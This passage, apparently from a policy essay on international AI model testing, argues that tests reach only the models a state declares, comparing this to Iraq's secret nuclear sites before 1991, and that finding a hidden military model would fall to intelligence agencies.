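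Tests also cover only the models a state admits to having. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq built others in secret. A government could likewise submit its companies' public models and keep a more dangerous one in a military laboratory. Even an independent institute could not find that model by testing the others. Each state would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to look for it, and those agencies would not need to take part in the tests.
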